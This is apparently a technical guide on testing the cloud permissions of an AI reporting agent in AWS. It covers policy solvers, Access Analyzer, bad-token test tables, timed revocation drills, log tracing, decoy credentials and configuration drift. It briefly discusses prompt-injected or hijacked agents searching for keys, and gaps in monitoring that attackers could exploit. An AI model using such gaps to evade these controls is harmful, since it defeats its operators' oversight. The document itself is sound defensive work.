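| Nobody | Reading the bucket | AWS refuses the read |
| The agent's account | Reading the bucket | AWS allows the read |

Zelkova examines one policy at a time. The bucket's policy never names the agent's role, so Zelkova finds that the policy doesn't allow the role to read, even when the policy trusts the role's account. If the role's own policy allows the read, Zelkova gives the same two answers whether the bucket's policy trusts that account or trusts nobody. AWS treats those two cases differently, so no rule that only combines Zelkova's answers can be right in both.

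Barnett and colleagues built a model that evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once for the role and once for its account. They compared it with AWS's real authorization engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the results always matched. The combinations varied whether each policy allowed or denied the request, but didn't cover all the ways a policy can be written, so the result still relies on Zelkova for single policies.

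They also wrote a program that followed AWS's documentation literally, and it got two unusual cases wrong. AWS has since corrected the documentation, but an administrator who worked out permissions by hand from the earlier text could have made the same mistakes.

### Using Access Analyzer

AWS customers can run this kind of analysis with IAM Access Analyzer, which looks for access from outside the organization, access from inside it, and unused access (AWS, *IAM Access Analyzer findings*). AWS added the analysis of internal access in June 2025. It covers storage buckets and two database services, and accounts for organization-wide limits as well as the policies on roles and resources (AWS, 2025).

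AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that customers have to select the resources for this internal access analysis. The payroll bucket would be more useful than `sales-exports` and `weekly_summary`, which the agent's owners might naturally choose, because the agent should never appear in the payroll bucket's findings.

According to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, Access Analyzer lists the access it finds and customers identify which of it they intended, so they don't have to write formal rules. This takes much less skill, but someone who approves forty findings without reading them may approve a real fault.

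The team can also check a policy before deploying it:

```bash
aws accessanalyzer check-no-new-access \
  --existing-policy-document file://approved.json \
  --new-policy-document file://proposed.json \
  --policy-type IDENTITY_POLICY
```

The result is `FAIL` if the proposed policy allows anything that the approved one doesn't. In an example from AWS, both policies list the same actions, but the new one lacks a condition, so it fails. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a second command, `check-access-not-granted`, which takes a list of forbidden access. For the reporting agent, the list could include creating access keys and assuming other roles.

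These tools analyse AWS policies, so they can't find a database password in a spreadsheet or a payroll dashboard that requires no login. They also don't show which Kubernetes users can start a pod under the agent's account. If the team sets the limit too high, a policy can pass the solver's check and still grant too much access.

Finding chains of access, like the one through `format-dates`, requires another tool that also accounts for which role each function and machine runs under. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning* states that preventing privilege escalation often takes this kind of analysis across services, and that existing third-party tools, which look for patterns in policy text, can miss real problems and report false ones.

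A more exact tool could use a solver to check each possible step. In an account with 300 roles, the first round would need 299 checks for each kind of step. At the median of 182 milliseconds that Barnett and colleagues measured for their model, each set of 299 would take less than a minute. Their service was internal to AWS when they published, so customers couldn't use it directly.

### A test table for the reporting agent

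Policy analysis predicts how AWS will treat a request, but the team has to send real requests to find out what happens in practice. An ordinary script should send them instead of the agent. If the team asks the agent to open the payroll files and the model declines, the team has tested the model's judgement but still doesn't know whether the role could have opened them.

The script should run in a pod created from the agent's own pod definition, so that it has the same account, software, configuration and network restrictions. If it runs on an administrator's laptop, it may use other credentials and reach the cloud by a different route.

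The team first prepares some harmless targets: a Kubernetes account called `control-test` with no cloud role, a dummy file in the payroll bucket, and a cloud user without permissions. An operator can then create a ten-minute token for the test account and copy it into the pod:

```bash
kubectl create token control-test --namespace reports \
  --audience cloud-token-service --duration 10m
```

| What the script tries | Expected result | What another result would mean |
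|---|---|---|
| Sign in with the correct token, read `week-02.csv` and add a test row | Everything succeeds | Something is broken, so the refusals below prove nothing |
| Sign in with the `model-api` token (wrong audience) | AWS refuses the sign-in, usually as an invalid token | A token stolen from the model provider would work here |
| Sign in with the `control-test` token (another agent's subject) | `AccessDenied` at sign-in | The subject test is missing or too loose |
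| Sign in with a token for the same account name from a test cluster (the equivalent of another organization) | AWS refuses the sign-in | The role accepts the wrong issuer |
| Sign in with an old token for the correct account (expired) | AWS refuses the sign-in because the token has expired | Old tokens in logs and backups still work |
| Sign in correctly, then read the dummy payroll file (another bucket) | The sign-in succeeds and the read gets `AccessDenied` | The role's permissions are too wide |
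| Sign in correctly, then create a key for the dummy user | The sign-in succeeds and the request gets `AccessDenied` | The agent can create credentials that outlast its own |

The script should repeat the successful test at the end to check that the connection didn't fail partway through. Since the agent can't delete rows, somebody else has to remove the test row. If AWS creates a key, an administrator should delete it immediately.

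A refusal shows that a control works only if that control caused it. If the wrong-audience token has also expired, the test may pass even though AWS would accept an unexpired one. Each bad token should therefore differ from the good one in only one respect.

The dummy payroll file also has to exist. When a caller isn't allowed to list a bucket, AWS returns `AccessDenied` for a missing file too, so a tester who mistyped its name would see the expected refusal even if the role could read every payroll file.

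The choice of test account also affects which mistakes the script can catch. A token for `control-test` in the `reports` namespace would expose a trust policy that accepts `reports:*`, but not one that accepts `reporting-agent*`. Adding a `reporting-agent-test` account and another account in `reports-dev` would catch more of the common mistakes. The script can still try only a few names, so it complements the solver but can't replace it.

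For Claude Tag's AWS connections, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to count the files in a bucket and then checking CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. This is a positive test only. If Claude reports a refusal, the log usually shows which control caused it:

| What CloudTrail shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No sign-in event | The request never reached AWS, often because its host isn't on the connection's list |
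| An invalid-token or provider error | The issuer's address in AWS is wrong |
| `AccessDenied` on the sign-in | The trust policy rejected the token |
| A successful sign-in and then a denied action | The role's permissions or another policy blocked it |

### Testing against another organization

With a shared issuer, the customer can't create the most important bad token, because only Anthropic can sign a token for another Claude Tag organization. For gateways, Anthropic's console can run the test itself. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshoot federated cloud access*, the console sends two empty requests to the gateway's address:

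1. One carries a token whose subject isn't the customer's organization. The gateway must reject it with status 401 or 403.
2. The other carries a token for a "Control subject" in the customer's organization. The gateway must accept it with a status in the 200s.

A gateway that rejects everything therefore fails the check. So does one that returns status 503 because it couldn't fetch Anthropic's public keys, even though it didn't accept the outsider's token. In Anthropic's sample gateway, the control subject has an empty list of permitted services, so the positive test doesn't require giving anyone real access.

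The check is well designed, but its coverage is narrow. It doesn't test whether one of the customer's agents can use another's access. An administrator can also skip it by entering a reason. After changing a connected gateway, the customer can normally rerun the check by entering the gateway's address again.

For AWS roles, as for Google Cloud, the console only requires the administrator to tick a box. The customer should at least read the trust policy or condition back from the cloud instead of relying on the file used to create it.

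A customer with its own authorization server can test the subject rule by changing the rule instead of the token. On a test copy of the server, an administrator replaces the expected organization ID with an invented one. The server should then refuse Claude's genuine token because the organization ID doesn't match. The administrator then restores the correct ID, and the server should accept the next token. If it accepts both tokens, it isn't checking the organization. The test copy should use the same code and settings as the real server, or the result may not apply to the real server.

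### Leftover keys

An agent may pass the successful test with a credential that its owners thought they had replaced. Anthropic's software libraries look for credentials in a fixed order and use the first they find, according to Anthropic:

1. Credentials that the program's code supplies directly
2. The `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` or `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN` environment variable
3. A profile named in `ANTHROPIC_PROFILE`
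4. The federation settings in the environment
5. The active profile, if there is one

An old API key in the environment overrides federation without visibly changing the agent's work. Running `ant auth status` inside the workload shows which credential source is in use, while running it on a developer's machine would show only that machine's settings. The command may miss a key written into the agent's code, so the team should also search the code.

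Anthropic recommends setting up federation alongside the existing key, removing the key from every place that supplies it, confirming that federation has taken over, and only then revoking the key. Revocation is also the most convincing test, because an agent that still depends on the key will stop working. The team should revoke the reporting agent's key on a day when someone can fix the Friday job, and wait for at least one successful run before considering the change complete.

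Access Analyzer can help find forgotten keys in AWS because it flags unused roles and access keys (AWS, 2025). It won't flag the shared storage key from the afternoon version as unused while four other scripts still use it. To find that kind of key, the team has to list the active keys and find out which programs use each one.

### A timed revocation drill

Before an emergency, the team should rehearse cutting off the agent. Podala Narasimha calls for a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, stops its pods, isolates them on the network and ends its sessions at the gateway.

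Stopping the pod is the quickest part, but it can make a drill look more successful than it was. A thief with a copied credential doesn't need the pod. The drill should therefore include a second machine, outside the cluster, with a copy of a current session and a valid identity token. For the reporting agent in AWS, it could go like this:

1. Every ten seconds, a script on the second machine uses the copied session to read a dummy file in `sales-exports`. It also tries to start a new session with the identity token.
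2. The person on call removes the agent's subject from the trust policy and notes the time.
3. The same person denies all existing sessions, for which AWS's console has a "Revoke active sessions" option, and notes the time again.
4. The script continues until both kinds of request have failed for ten minutes without interruption.
5. The team restores access and confirms that the agent can complete its normal job.

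Suppose the person on call revokes the sessions at 14:02:05. The last successful read is at 14:03:20 and the first refusal is at 14:03:30, so revocation took between 75 and 85 seconds. The script has to keep reading after the first refusal because the change may reach some of the cloud's servers before others, and a later read might still succeed.

The identity token has to stay valid throughout the drill. If it expires, new sign-ins will fail for that reason, and the team will learn nothing about the trust policy. A token with an hour left is enough.

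The team should also time the human steps, such as finding the instructions and someone with permission to edit the role. If those take forty minutes, cutting the technical delay from 80 seconds to 20 would hardly matter. To make the timing realistic, someone who didn't write the instructions should carry them out.

### Following one file through three logs

After a breach, investigators need to connect the stolen file to the agent that read it. The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues lists the minimum that an audit record must contain. Some of this is easy to find for the reporting agent, but some of it isn't:

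| What AIMS requires | Where the team could find it |
|---|---|
| The agent's authenticated identifier | The token's subject in the AWS sign-in record |
| The user or system it acts for, if any | Not applicable to the Friday job |
| The resource or tool | The bucket and file name in the storage record |
| The action and whether it was allowed | The storage record |
| The time and a number linking related records | Every log has the time, but the three have no shared number |
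| Any risk assessment that affected the decision | Nothing in this setup makes one |
| Any revocation or other response, and its cause | AWS records the policy change, and the team has to record why it made it |

The agent's role should have no permission to alter these records, and it is safer to keep a copy in a separate account that the team's ordinary administrators can't change.

For the read of `week-02.csv`, an investigator would join these records:

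| Log | Example of what it shows | How to find the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | At 07:00:02, the API server issued a token for `reporting-agent` in a particular pod | Look for the same account name shortly afterwards |
| AWS token service | At 07:00:05, a token with that subject obtained the reporting role | Look for the temporary access key ID that AWS issued |
| Storage | At 07:00:09, a session with that access key ID read `week-02.csv` | |

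The link between the cluster and AWS is the weakest, because two pods under the same service account could sign in within seconds of each other. The agent's code can use its run ID as the AWS session name, which makes records easier to find but doesn't prove the caller's identity.

The necessary logs may not exist. Google Cloud keeps data-access logs off by default, according to Anthropic, so an administrator has to turn them on for the token service and for storage to follow Claude Tag's requests. If Claude acts as a service account, the administrator also needs the log for the service that issues that account's credentials, because the storage log shows only the service account as the caller. The token service's log also helps with testing because it records why Google refused a token, which Claude's error message doesn't show. In AWS, CloudTrail doesn't record individual file reads unless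 an administrator turns that on.

An investigator may also look for the sign-in event in the wrong AWS region. Anthropic says Claude signs in through AWS's global address, so the event appears in US East (N. Virginia) even if the bucket is elsewhere, and it can take a few minutes to arrive. A team should trace one harmless read from start to finish before an incident occurs.

### Alerts and decoys

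Even a complete log won't reveal a breach promptly unless something checks it. The team can test this with the refusals in the test table by checking, after the script runs, whether each refusal caused an alert and how long the alert took. Podala Narasimha considers a sudden rise in refused calls a strong sign of an attempted prompt injection.

AWS won't refuse requests from an attacker who stays within the agent's permissions, so the team needs to know what normal activity looks like to catch one. This is easy for the reporting agent, which signs in on Fridays and reads one file. A sign-in on Tuesday, or a run that reads twenty files, should trigger an alert. The team can test these alerts by signing in on a Tuesday and reading twenty old files. For an agent whose work varies from day to day, unusual activity is much harder to define, and false alarms will be more common.

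A decoy credential is a key or token that no legitimate program uses, so false alarms should be rare. For example, a team could create a cloud user with no permissions, put its key in a file called `old-storage-key.txt`, and set an alert for any request that uses the key. If the alert goes off, someone or something has found the key and tried it.

The team should put the decoy key where a hijacked agent or a thief would look, such as a code folder or the agent's shared files. The key must not have any real permissions, even to make it more convincing. Someone also has to use it once to confirm that the alert works.

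A decoy credential triggers an alert only when someone tries to use it, so a decoy among the production passwords in the NordLayer case might never have triggered one.

Watching for attempts to open the decoy file would give an earlier warning. Podala Narasimha's Tetragon rule for sandboxes works this way. But backup programs and security scanners may open the file for legitimate reasons, so the team would have to exclude them.

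A decoy also works among files the agent is allowed to read. The team could put a file of invented figures called `week-99.csv` in `sales-exports`. The Friday job would never request it, but an attacker copying the whole bucket probably would. This is one of the few simple ways to notice the theft of old sales files that the role is allowed to read. It wouldn't help against a hostile instruction that changes only this week's figures.

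### Drift

A configuration that passes every test today may fail next month. A developer adds a permission to solve an urgent problem, an administrator widens a bucket's policy for another team, or a new copy of the agent's settings brings back an old key. This gradual departure from the access the team approved is called drift. Podala Narasimha lists it as a remaining risk of the Kubernetes architecture, whose safeguards depend on many separate policies staying consistent.

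Comparing each new policy only with the previous one can hide drift. If five reviewers each approve one small addition, every decision may look reasonable, but the final policy contains all five. The team should keep the original two-statement policy as a fixed reference and compare each new version with it as well. When the agent's job changes, somebody should approve a new reference.

Checks before deployment miss changes that people make directly in the cloud console. Access Analyzer's inside view rescans the selected resources every day. If the permissions of a role that already had access change, the scan produces a new finding, which gives whoever reviewed the old one a reason to look again. AWS Config, which tracks changes to cloud resources, can also run a Zelkova check whenever a policy changes.

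These automatic checks can be late. AWS says that Access Analyzer occasionally doesn't receive notice of a changed policy, and that findings can take up to six hours to appear after certain changes to buckets with multi-region access points. An attacker could use the new access in the meantime.

The interval between tests also limits how soon the team can find a fault. If faults are equally likely to appear at any time, a test every 30 days finds them after 15 days on average, compared with half a day for a daily test. Cheap tests should therefore run often. For the reporting agent, a reasonable schedule would be:

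| Test | Repeat after | Repeat at least |
|---|---|---|
| Policy comparison | Any proposed change to a trust or permission policy | Daily, on the policies stored in the cloud |
| Test table | Changes to the cluster, issuer, role or network | Monthly |
| Leftover keys | A new version of the agent or its settings | Before every Friday run |
| Revocation drill | Changes to the procedure or to the people on call | Twice a year |
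| Log tracing, alerts and decoys | Changes to logging or alert settings | Every three months |

How often to test is a matter of judgement, but an agent that can make payments should be tested more often than one that writes a sales summary. A change should prompt an immediate test, because waiting for the next scheduled one could leave a new fault in place for weeks.
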